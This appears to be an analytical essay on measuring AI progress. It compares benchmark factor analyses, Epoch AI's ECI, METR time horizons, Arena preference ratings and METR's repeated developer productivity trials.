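Epoch AI calls its second component "Claudiness". It gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was of borderline significance in a parallel analysis, but Epoch AI still takes it seriously because it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps.

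Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a second factor that splits models in a similar way but groups tests differently. Four of the top five models on it were Claude models, and GPT-5.4 was among the bottom five. The factor separates coding and long documents from web search and competition maths, so it puts some agentic tests on the same side as maths, whereas Epoch AI's factor puts agentic tests and maths on opposite sides. The age of the tests may be part of the reason, since two of the five tests at the maths end are competitions from 2026, held after all of the top five models had come out.

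Krakauer's second component separates school arithmetic and short programming tasks from harder maths and science questions. He also removed the first component and correlated the remainders of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. The method itself produces most of that negative mean. When the first component is nearly a plain average, a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, so a higher remainder on one test requires lower ones on others. If the remainders have equal variance across the five tests, their mean correlation must be −0.25, even if they are pure noise. The mean is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the grouping of particular tests could still be informative.

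The studies therefore agree much better on the first factor than on the second, so it is risky to treat the second as a definite ability such as "reasoning" or "agency". It may depend mostly on which companies and tests a sample includes.

Some kinds of test are consistently more weakly related to the general factor. In Epoch AI's analysis, 12 tests make up 80% of the first component's weight, and none of the second component's vision or computer-use tests is among them. In the larger collection, the tests most weakly related to the general factor covered reading scanned documents, keeping to a supplied text, safety, extremely hard maths and finding details in long conversations. Even the weakest had about half the weight it would have if all the tests counted equally. On the hardest maths, most models may score so close to zero that much of the difference between their scores is luck. The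 other weakly related tests probably require something that exam-style questions don't.

A single score can also mislead about individual models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field.

### Predicting scores that the method hasn't seen

Adding factors always improves a model's fit to the scores used to find them, because each factor gives the model more freedom to match those scores. It is fairer to compare models by withholding some scores and testing which model predicts them better.

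Suppose a fifth model in the invented table scores 60% on maths and 50% on science, and its coding score is hidden. With one factor, the best estimate of its overall level is 5 points above average, so it should score 55% on coding. With two factors, its science score suggests that its overall level is average, and its extra 10 points in maths suggest a lean away from coding, so it should score 40%. The second prediction will be better if that lean is real, but worse if the model was just lucky in maths.

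Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors, and got the smallest errors with two. Two factors also worked best for predicting newer models' scores from older models, with scores converted to log-odds. This is better evidence for a second factor than a share of variance, because noise doesn't help predict hidden scores. It doesn't mean that the second factor matters as much as the first, which accounted for at least 78% of the variance in their complete groups.

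The final method, BenchPress, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's average level and the benchmark's average difficulty, then adds a two-factor correction. With half of a model's scores hidden, its typical error was 4.6 percentage points. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Removing every other benchmark in the same subject category did not detectably change the errors, but removing closely correlated benchmarks increased them.

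Ruan and colleagues also had more success with three components than with one. They used only results from weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and found that its performance depended mainly on programming ability. Kearns separated a model's size from its abilities, assuming that size influences several abilities and that these produce the test scores, with some error. This method predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than Ruan's, and no single factor dominated any longer. The apparent single ability may therefore be several abilities that all improve as models get larger.

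A second factor, Claudiness, is one reason the ECI and METR's time horizon can disagree about a particular model. A model that is relatively strong at agentic software work should have a longer horizon than its ECI score predicts, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. But GPT-5.2's horizon was also longer than predicted, so Claudiness can't be the whole explanation.

### What a strong first factor leaves open

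A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out about human tests in 1916. If there were 100 independent abilities and each test drew on 60 of them at random, any two tests would share 36 on average, which gives a correlation of 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64% of the variance.

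Epoch AI similarly distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The difference matters for forecasts because, in a contingent world, broad progress would continue only as long as companies kept paying for improvement in each area.

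The choice of tests also affects the result. If nine of ten tests were copies of one another and the tenth was unrelated, the first component would account for 90% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's tests have a milder form of this problem, because nine of the 12 came from parts of one benchmark, MMLU. Their three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. They acknowledge that such a narrow selection may have inflated the general factor.

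The models aren't independent either. Suppose a leaderboard contains 50 slightly altered copies of a weak model and 50 of a strong one. Nearly every test will separate the two groups, so a dominant factor will appear even though there are only two distinct models. Ilić and Gignac reduced this risk by cutting 3,862 models to 591, mainly by removing those with similar scores or names. Two less strict selections gave very similar results, so near-copies probably didn't create the factor. But models with different names can still be derived from the same original. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

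Model size and release date also explain part of the factor, though the amount varies. In the sample of 591 models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, which accounts for about 29% of the factor's variance. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That was still more than chance would produce, unlike the second component's share.

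None of these methods can show that the general factor measures useful ability. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such a factor measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but distinct from it. Researchers take *g* in people seriously largely because separate studies found that it predicts job performance. The studies of AI models have so far predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. To establish a similar link for AI, researchers would have to show that a model's factor score predicts results at work, such as how many of its code changes maintainers accept or how many freelance projects it completes to a client's standard.

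## Whether the measures agree on how fast AI is improving

The ECI predicts METR's time horizons closely, but a close fit doesn't show that the two measures agree about speed. Suppose that an index and the logarithm of the horizon both rise in straight lines, where t is time in years:

index = a + bt

log₂(horizon) = c + dt

The index gains b points a year and the horizon doubles d times a year. Removing t from the two equations leaves

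log₂(horizon) = (c − ad/b) + (d/b) × index

This is an exact straight line, so the correlation is 1 for any positive b and d. If b is 10 and d is 2, the fitted conversion is five points per doubling. If d is 4, the horizon grows twice as fast, but the fit is still perfect because the conversion falls to 2.5 points per doubling.

If two measures agree, a formula fitted on older models to convert one measure into the other should still work for newer models, and both should show progress speeding up or slowing down at about the same time. The formula should also work among models released within a few months of one another, where a match can't come just from both measures rising over time.

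### A conversion fixed beforehand

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it equated one doubling of the horizon with about five ECI points. By that conversion, an index that gains s points a year implies a doubling every 365 × 5/s days. The table applies this formula to slopes Epoch AI estimated from data up to December 2025 and to its September 2026 update. The GPT-4 to GPT-5 slope is a simple calculation from the two models' scores. The last column uses four points per doubling, which fits METR's newer horizons better.

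| Period | ECI points a year | Doubling time at 5 points | Doubling time at 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 228 days | 183 days |
| March 2023 to August 2025 (GPT-4 to GPT-5) | 10 | 183 days | 146 days |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15 | 122 days | 97 days |
| September 2024 to June 2026 (reasoning models) | 14 | 130 days | 104 days |

METR's January 2026 update gave horizon doubling times of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. Over the periods closest to the first two, Epoch AI's index (ECI) gives doubling times of 122 and 183 days, so METR's trend is about 40% faster in both cases. In a year, the horizon would grow 17-fold at a doubling time of 89 days and 8-fold at 122 days. The 196-day figure has no counterpart because the longest ECI series starts in December 2021.

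Uncertainty in the ECI slope doesn't explain the gap by itself. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope after April 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year, which implies a doubling time of 101 to 140 days at five points per doubling. METR's March 2026 correction would lengthen its 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

The conversion varies depending on which two models are used to calculate it. The table below shows the results for different pairs, without mixing time horizons from METR's older and newer task collections.

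| Models compared | ECI scores from | METR's tasks | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | December 2025 | Older, 170 tasks | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Older, 170 tasks | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | September 2026 | Newer, 228 tasks | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | September 2026 | Newer, 228 tasks | 3.8 |

For GPT-4 and GPT-5, the conversion fell from 5.2 to 4.0 points. Their ECI scores hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall comes from METR's new tasks, which widened the gap between weaker and stronger models. The fall is not evidence that AI had started to improve faster at long tasks than at everything else.

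The choice of model matters nearly as much. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same ECI, but Opus 4.5's horizon on the older tasks was twice as long. Ending the comparison at Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5 therefore lowers the conversion by a full point, even on the same tasks. GPT-4's ECI is also uncertain. Its interval in the September 2026 table is 120.8 to 130.1, so the conversion between GPT-4 and GPT-5 could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.9 points per doubling.

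If four ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the ECI implies a doubling every 97 days since April 2024, close to METR's 89. However, that conversion comes from the same horizons that produced the 89-day trend, so much of the agreement follows from the conversion itself. With the conversion that Epoch AI fixed in advance, the two measures differ by about 40%. Both measures show fast progress, but they don't agree closely enough to establish whether the horizon doubles every three months or every four.

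### Whether both measures sped up in 2024

Both measures changing pace at the same time would be better evidence that they agree, because a constant conversion between them can't create a matching change. Epoch AI fitted the highest ECI score at each date with a single straight line and with two lines joined at a bend, then compared the fits. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, or 1.85 times as fast. The same kind of analysis showed a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

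These results are loosely compatible. The 90% interval for the ECI's speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, which includes METR's 1.4. The interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which just misses METR's date of October 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, a line with a bend fitted better than a single straight line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

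The next table uses the individual scores behind this analysis to show how well the timing matches. It counts every five points of ECI gain as one doubling and compares the results with METR's older horizons for the same models.

| From | To | Time between releases | Doublings implied by the ECI | Doublings METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 13 months | 0.3 | 0.3 |
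| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 months | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | 6 months | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 8 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Both measures barely moved for the 13 months after GPT-4, then rose by about four and a half doublings in the next 16. This is fairly good evidence that they recorded the same acceleration. The timing within that rise differs, with the fastest gains coming with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's data but continuing through o1 in the ECI's. Noise could explain the difference, since METR's interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran from 9 to 34 minutes, nearly two doublings. METR also ran o1 at medium reasoning effort, while the ECI used high effort.

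Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the usual explanation for the bend in April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September. Epoch AI's later figures suggest why the dates differ. Its September 2026 analysis fits a separate line to each kind of model. The line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models and climbs more than twice as fast. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two meet in February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to join will therefore tend to place the bend several months before the jump that caused it.

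Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from maths benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. It compared eight ways of describing the trend, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and smooth curves that steepen over time. The steepest curve was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

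The study tested each curve on scores later than those used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024, measured their errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the maths index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. Forecasts depend on the choice of curve, since progress would stay steady under the two straight lines but keep speeding up under a hyperbola.

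Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

The three measures also overlap, so their shared acceleration is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The ECI now includes METR's horizons and several of the same maths benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that all three concentrate on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check and which companies have targeted in training. The study is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up in other kinds of work.

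### Whether new tests created the speed-up

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that the bend may not reflect a change in the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. An index that adds such tests can rise faster even if no skill is improving faster.

For example, suppose models steadily gain three units a year in reasoning and one in factual knowledge. If the tests give the two skills equal weight, the index rises by two units a year. If newer tests give reasoning 80% of the weight, the index rises by 2.6 units a year, an apparent speed-up of 30%.

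Lewis finds a sign of such a change in the ECI's estimates. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so a given gain in capability raises their scores more. The ratio is about two if the fit leaves out Epoch AI's mild penalty on extreme values.

Lewis's explanation for METR's horizons is similar. METR combines very short software tasks, each a single action, with longer ones that require many actions in a row. If a model performs each step correctly 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. The same improvement therefore adds five percentage points on a single-action task and 25 on a ten-step one. He points out that METR's raw scores start to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the very short tasks run out.

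This evidence has other explanations. The ECI's formula allows for differences in steepness, so it may have handled the newer tests correctly. Older tests might also look less steep because most models in the data are now too strong for them, which leaves few informative scores. Lewis didn't recalculate the index separately for older and newer tests, because having less data in each group could obscure a real bend as easily as a false one.

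WeirdML doesn't help to choose between the explanations. Lewis expects no bend there because it is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, and Epoch AI expects none because companies haven't trained for its conditions. The maths index covers only one subject and still sped up, so a shift from general knowledge to maths and coding can't be the full explanation. Lewis replies that the index's one benchmark from before 2024 is 30% to 40% less steep than the others, and that the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

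The timing also weakens his argument somewhat. The ECI's mix of tests changed when researchers published new benchmarks. METR's short tasks give way to long ones at a particular level of difficulty, which models reach whenever they are good enough. For both distortions to produce a bend in 2024, the best models had to reach METR's longer tasks at about the time the new benchmarks appeared. That could be a coincidence, whereas a real improvement from reasoning models would affect both measures at once. A real acceleration in maths and coding seems more likely than not, but it could be considerably smaller than the published slopes suggest.

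### Models released at the same time

The conversion should also work among models of similar age. Ten models released between 16 April and 7 August 2025 appear in both METR's older data and the ECI table from December 2025. Their ECI scores range from 139.6 for gpt-oss-120b to 150 for GPT-5, and their horizons range from 31 to 137 minutes.

Across these ten models, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.62. This is much weaker than in the fits across several years, as we should expect when models differ less. With only ten models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this far from zero about 6% of the time.

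Fitting a line to predict the horizon from the ECI gives 6.9 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, while fitting one to predict the ECI from the horizon gives 2.6. Noise makes the first figure too high and the second too low, so the underlying conversion probably lies between them. Four and five points are both within that range, so the comparison is consistent with the conversion over time but too imprecise to confirm it.

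The ECI and METR's horizons rank some pairs of models in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2 on the ECI in June 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 143.8 that August. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, Gemini's horizon should have been about 1.4 times as long as Opus's, but METR measured 39 minutes for Gemini and 114 for Opus. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had a slightly higher ECI than Claude Opus 4.6, at 156.2 against 155.0, but its horizon was less than half as long.

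In both pairs the Claude model had the longer horizon, as expected from the Claude models' relative strength in agentic coding. A company that specialises in long software tasks can therefore raise METR's trend faster than the ECI's. If different companies lead the two series at different times, the series will show different rates of improvement even when each measurement is accurate.

### Whether every doubling is an equal step

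METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let the relationship between time and difficulty bend:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is a steepness common to all the models. The function f converts human time into difficulty, and it can be flat or steep in places but can't fall. If f is a straight line, this becomes METR's formula with one shared steepness.

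The resulting line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. On METR's scale, 30 minutes is almost four doublings above 2 minutes, or about 17 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

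The new formula predicted how models would do on families of related tasks left out of the fitting, and it beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to separate from noise. The flat stretch is therefore a finding about the GPT-4 era more than about the newest models.

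The best models crossed this stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, which includes the disputed acceleration. The stretch has little effect on the overall trend, even though horizons could rise quickly where tasks hardly get harder, because METR's straight-line formula uses each model's results on every task. Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of ability, α, and found the two almost identical once they were on the same scale, with an R² of 0.996.

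METR's graph therefore works better as a scale of ability than as a literal measure of minutes. The flat stretch probably didn't create the 2024 bend, but the analysis can't rule out Lewis's explanation, because it assumes the same steepness for short and long tasks. If METR's published horizons are in effect ability scores, their agreement with the ECI, which is also an ability score, is less surprising and doesn't confirm that the tasks AI can handle are doubling in length at regular intervals.

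### Progress beyond 16 hours

Newer models have made the comparison harder, because their horizons are close to or beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable readings. Lewis's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours (719 minutes). Six months later, the horizon would be 49 hours if it doubled every 89 days and 34 hours if it doubled every 122 days. Both trends pass 16 hours before the end of March, so METR could tell them apart only by measuring horizons two or three times as long as its limit.

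METR therefore can't use its 50% horizon to tell whether progress continued at the same pace through the rest of 2026, sped up again or slowed, or to check what the ECI shows for that period. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026, 12.5 points above GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on the newer tasks, that gap implies a horizon for Claude Fable 5 of about 20 hours if each doubling takes five ECI points, or 31 hours if it takes four. METR's tasks can't show which estimate is closer.

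METR can still track newer models for a while with its 80% horizons. Adding longer tasks would extend the 50% series but bring back the problem of unequal steps. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours were nearly as easy for AI as 30-hour tasks, the horizon could jump with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving.

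## Whether people's preferences rank and space models as tests do

The tests behind the ECI and METR's time horizon require someone to decide in advance what counts as success. On the Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors judge the answers by their own standards. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. According to Codesota's *AI Text Arena*, voters learn which models wrote the answers only after voting. The site fits ratings to all the votes at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo.

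These ratings are a fairly independent check on test scores. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so no fixed answer key can leak, and training a model on answers that a program can mark raises its rating only if people like the answers it then gives. Votes can also be distorted, for example by voters' taste for long or neatly formatted answers.

### How closely votes and tests agree

Two 2026 papers on other subjects compared Arena ratings with test-based indices to check that their results didn't depend on which index they used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between Arena ratings and the ECI across 53 models, and a rank correlation of 0.92. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests. The index's rank correlation with Arena ratings was 0.75 across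 20 models, the lowest of the paper's six comparisons. Its rank correlation with GPQA Diamond was 0.97, though only 15 of the models had GPQA scores.

A rank correlation of 0.75 among 20 models means that the two orders typically differ by about four places, compared with about one place at 0.97 among 15 models. But GPQA Diamond is one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, so 0.97 is too high a standard for judging votes. Epoch AI's median correlation for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, so the Arena agrees with this index about as well as two ordinary tests agree with each other, although agreement with a composite should be somewhat higher.

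The two papers' results may not conflict either. With only 20 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.75 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.90. Both samples also mix old and new models, which inflates the correlations.

Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that test language models, and calculated how far each paper's best model trailed the best one available at the time. The median lag was 10.45 ECI points and was growing by 4.07 points a year. Measured in Arena ratings, the lag was 94 points and was growing by 29 a year. Both measures therefore show a growing lag, but this is a weak test of whether they agree, because any scale that puts newer models above older ones will show most papers lagging.

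The sizes of these lags give more evidence about spacing. The median lag implies 9.0 rating points per ECI point, whereas yearly growth implies 7.1. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with five assumed delays between testing a model and publishing the paper, and yearly growth gave the lower conversion every time. Newer models may therefore be less widely spaced in votes than on the ECI. This is only a hint, since a median and an average slope needn't convert at the same rate, and Arena ratings covered fewer of the papers.

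### Style, selective submission and indistinguishable answers

Style is the easiest cause of disagreement to measure. The Arena's method adds a term for it to the rating formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ(s_A − s_B)

θ is a model's strength, s is a feature of its answer such as length, and γ is how much voters like that feature. If a longer answer wins 60% of the time between equally good models, a model that always writes the longer one gains about 70 rating points in a table that ignores style.

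LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, controlled for style, meaning answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In a copy of the early-2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, xAI's Grok-3 preview ranked first without style control and third with it.

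Wang and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much style explains the disagreement between votes and tests. They studied which tasks models choose, and six of their measures of how consistent and strong those choices are tend to improve with capability. The average rank correlation with these measures, ignoring sign, was 0.50 for plain Arena ratings, 0.58 for style-controlled ratings and 0.68 for the ECI. Style control therefore closes a bit less than half the gap between votes and tests. The estimate is rough because the ECI covered only 16 of the 20 models.

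Style control can also correct too little or too much. It adjusts for length and formatting but not for flattery or a confident tone. And a longer answer may be better because it contains more, in which case adjusting for length removes part of a real difference in quality.

Selective submission is another cause. Some companies have privately tested several versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best score. Luck alone adds little if each version gets plenty of votes. With an error bar of ±6 points, the luckiest of ten equally good versions would score about 5 points too high on average, and new votes would soon remove the advantage. The gain is larger when voters like some versions more than others. If the versions' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten would be about 31 points above the average, and that lead would last as more votes came in.

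A company that picks the version of its model most popular with voters may get a higher rating without better test scores. LMArena (2025) restricts the leaderboard to generally available models, so a company can't keep a listing for a version that the public never gets, but it can still use voters' preferences to choose which version to release. This selection distorts a trend only while it is spreading or intensifying.

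Votes may also fail to separate strong models because both answers are good enough. Suppose that on a share e of prompts voters see no difference and choose at random, and on the rest the better model wins with probability q. Its overall chance of winning is

P = e/2 + (1 − e)q

If q is 90% and e is zero, P is 90%, which is a lead of 382 rating points. If e rises to 80%, P falls to 58% and the lead to 56 points. If e is 90%, a model can lead by only 35 points even if it wins every contest in which voters see a difference. Easy prompts can therefore limit how far a new model pulls ahead of a good old one, even though Arena ratings have no fixed maximum.

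*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) scored each model by how consistently it picked the same winner when judging contests between other models. These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena ratings overall, but 0.74 among weak models, 0.76 among middling ones and 0.12 among strong ones. Correlations usually shrink when the models compared span a narrower range, but only the one for strong models nearly disappeared. This could be either because voters can't tell strong models apart or because the consistency score stops improving once models judge well.

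The remaining possibility is that people value something the tests don't measure, such as clarity or tact. This is the best explanation when a disagreement remains after controlling for style and also appears on hard prompts, where the answers should visibly differ. The kind of prompt does affect the top model's lead. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text leaderboard by 7 points, but it led by only 1 point on software and IT prompts, which account for about a third of all votes (Arena, 2026).

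### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. At 7 to 9 rating points per ECI point, people should prefer Fable 5's answers to Opus 4.6's 58% to 60% of the time. But the November leaderboard from Arena (2026) rates Fable 5 at 1,504 and Opus 4.6 at 1,503, which implies that voters prefer Fable 5 about 50.1% of the time.

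A shortage of votes can't explain this. Codesota listed Opus 4.6 with an error bar of ±6 points in the spring. If both models have error bars of that size now, they are statistically tied, and Fable 5's true lead is probably no more than 10 points. The ECI gap predicts a lead of 53 to 68 points, far more than the error bars allow.

The Remote Labor Index, like the ECI, separates Fable 5 from Opus 4.6. Fable 5 succeeded on nearly four times as many projects, so human judges can evidently see the difference when the task takes a professional many hours.

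Easy prompts alone seem unlikely to explain the tie, because they would have to make up nearly all the votes. A 10-point lead is a win rate of 51.4%. If Fable 5 won 80% of the contests in which voters saw a difference, those contests could be at most about 5% of the total, which seems low for a site where a third of the votes concern software and IT. More likely, Fable 5 has an advantage on hard prompts, partly offset by something voters like less about its answers. Style-controlled ratings on hard prompts alone would help test this. If Fable 5 had a large lead there, easy prompts and style would explain the tie, and the ECI gap would still be credible. If it didn't, the ECI would be measuring something that matters little in conversation.

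### Growth in the top rating

The table shows the highest Arena rating over time. The first two figures come from copies of the leaderboard on Hugging Face and in Codesota's *Model arena, by the numbers* (2026) and its companion page.

| Date | Top model | Rating | Expected wins against the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Grok-3 preview | 1,404 | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1,502 | 64% |
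| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 54% |

The top rating rose by 98 points in roughly a year, then by 25 in eight months, a rate of about 37 a year. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models shows no such slowdown. It rises by 14 ECI points a year up to June 2026, which would mean a gain of 66 to 84 rating points over eight months. With a gain that large, the new leader would have beaten the old one 59% to 62% of the time, whereas the actual 25-point gain corresponds to 54%.

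The second interval is more reliable because the scale hardly moved between its two dates. Opus 4.6 was at 1,501 in March and 1,503 in November. No model provides a similar check between the early-2025 figure and the later ones, and the site changed its rules in between. For example, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a new filter in September 2025 that removed mistaken requests for images from the text votes. The drop in pace could therefore be smaller or larger than it looks.

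The two measures also have different leaders. Fable 5.2 had one of the two highest ECI scores in mid-November, but its Arena rating was 1,502, a point below Opus 4.6's. The rise in the top Arena rating since March came mostly from Google's Gemini 4 models. If Google had released them a few months later, the top rating would barely have risen in that time, regardless of ECI scores.

None of these figures goes back far enough to show whether progress measured by votes sped up along with the ECI in April 2024. Researchers could check by tracking the best rating among the models released by each date, using a single leaderboard with style control and only hard prompts. They would have to allow for models that the Arena has retired. Voters never compare a new model directly with retired ones, so its lead over them depends on a chain of comparisons with models in between, made on prompts from different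 years.

Over longer spans, the votes do support the tests. If the scale held, people would now prefer the top model to the early-2025 leader about two-thirds of the time in blind comparisons. Leaked test questions can't explain that preference, because voters write their own prompts. The votes are much less useful for judging the speed of progress, because a slowdown could come from better models or from voters who no longer see a difference. A slowdown would count against the ECI's trend only if it also appeared on prompts hard enough to make the best models' answers visibly different.

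## What repeated developer trials can say about change over time

A trial measures uplift at one date, so measuring a trend takes at least two trials that differ in little except the AI tools. Repeated trials could keep measuring progress after models have mastered a benchmark. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference series, Becker pointed out that speedups can still grow at that point, for example from 1.5 times to 3 or 5 times. But repeated trials are hard to compare because better tools also change which developers will take part and which tasks they bring, as METR found when it repeated its own trial.

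### METR's second trial

The new trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer or less mature. As before, developers proposed their own tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
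|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, partly because participants said so, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were nonetheless sharing the 18% figure as a new finding.

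METR's main worry is that the trial missed some developers and tasks. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. The more time developers expect AI to save them, the more they give up by joining such a trial, so those who refused were probably the ones AI helps most, or at least the ones who think it does.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take one hour each with AI and two hours without. Losing AI on half of them adds five hours of work. The study pays for all fifteen hours, which comes to $2,250 at the old rate and $750 at the new one, so the second offer is much easier to refuse. METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but it changed the pay while expectations were rising, so the trial can't separate their effects.

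Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Withholding tasks from a trial can lower the measured saving, as an invented example shows. A developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 90 minutes and the other four to 30, so the average with AI is 66 minutes, a saving of 34%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is 25%. If the developer withholds all four, it is 10%. A fair coin flip still decides which of the remaining tasks are done with AI, but those tasks become less representative as more are withheld.

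The effect on a trend can be worse. Suppose that a year earlier AI had saved 10% on all ten tasks, and the developer had submitted every one. Better tools then greatly increase the saving on four of the tasks, and the developer stops submitting those. The true saving has risen from 10% to 34%, but both trials show 10% because the second leaves out the only tasks on which the saving grew.

Some developers dropped tasks after they were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. This is a more serious problem than withholding tasks before assignment, because it makes the two groups of tasks different. If developers drop the tasks that are hardest without AI, the remaining no-AI tasks take less time on average, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

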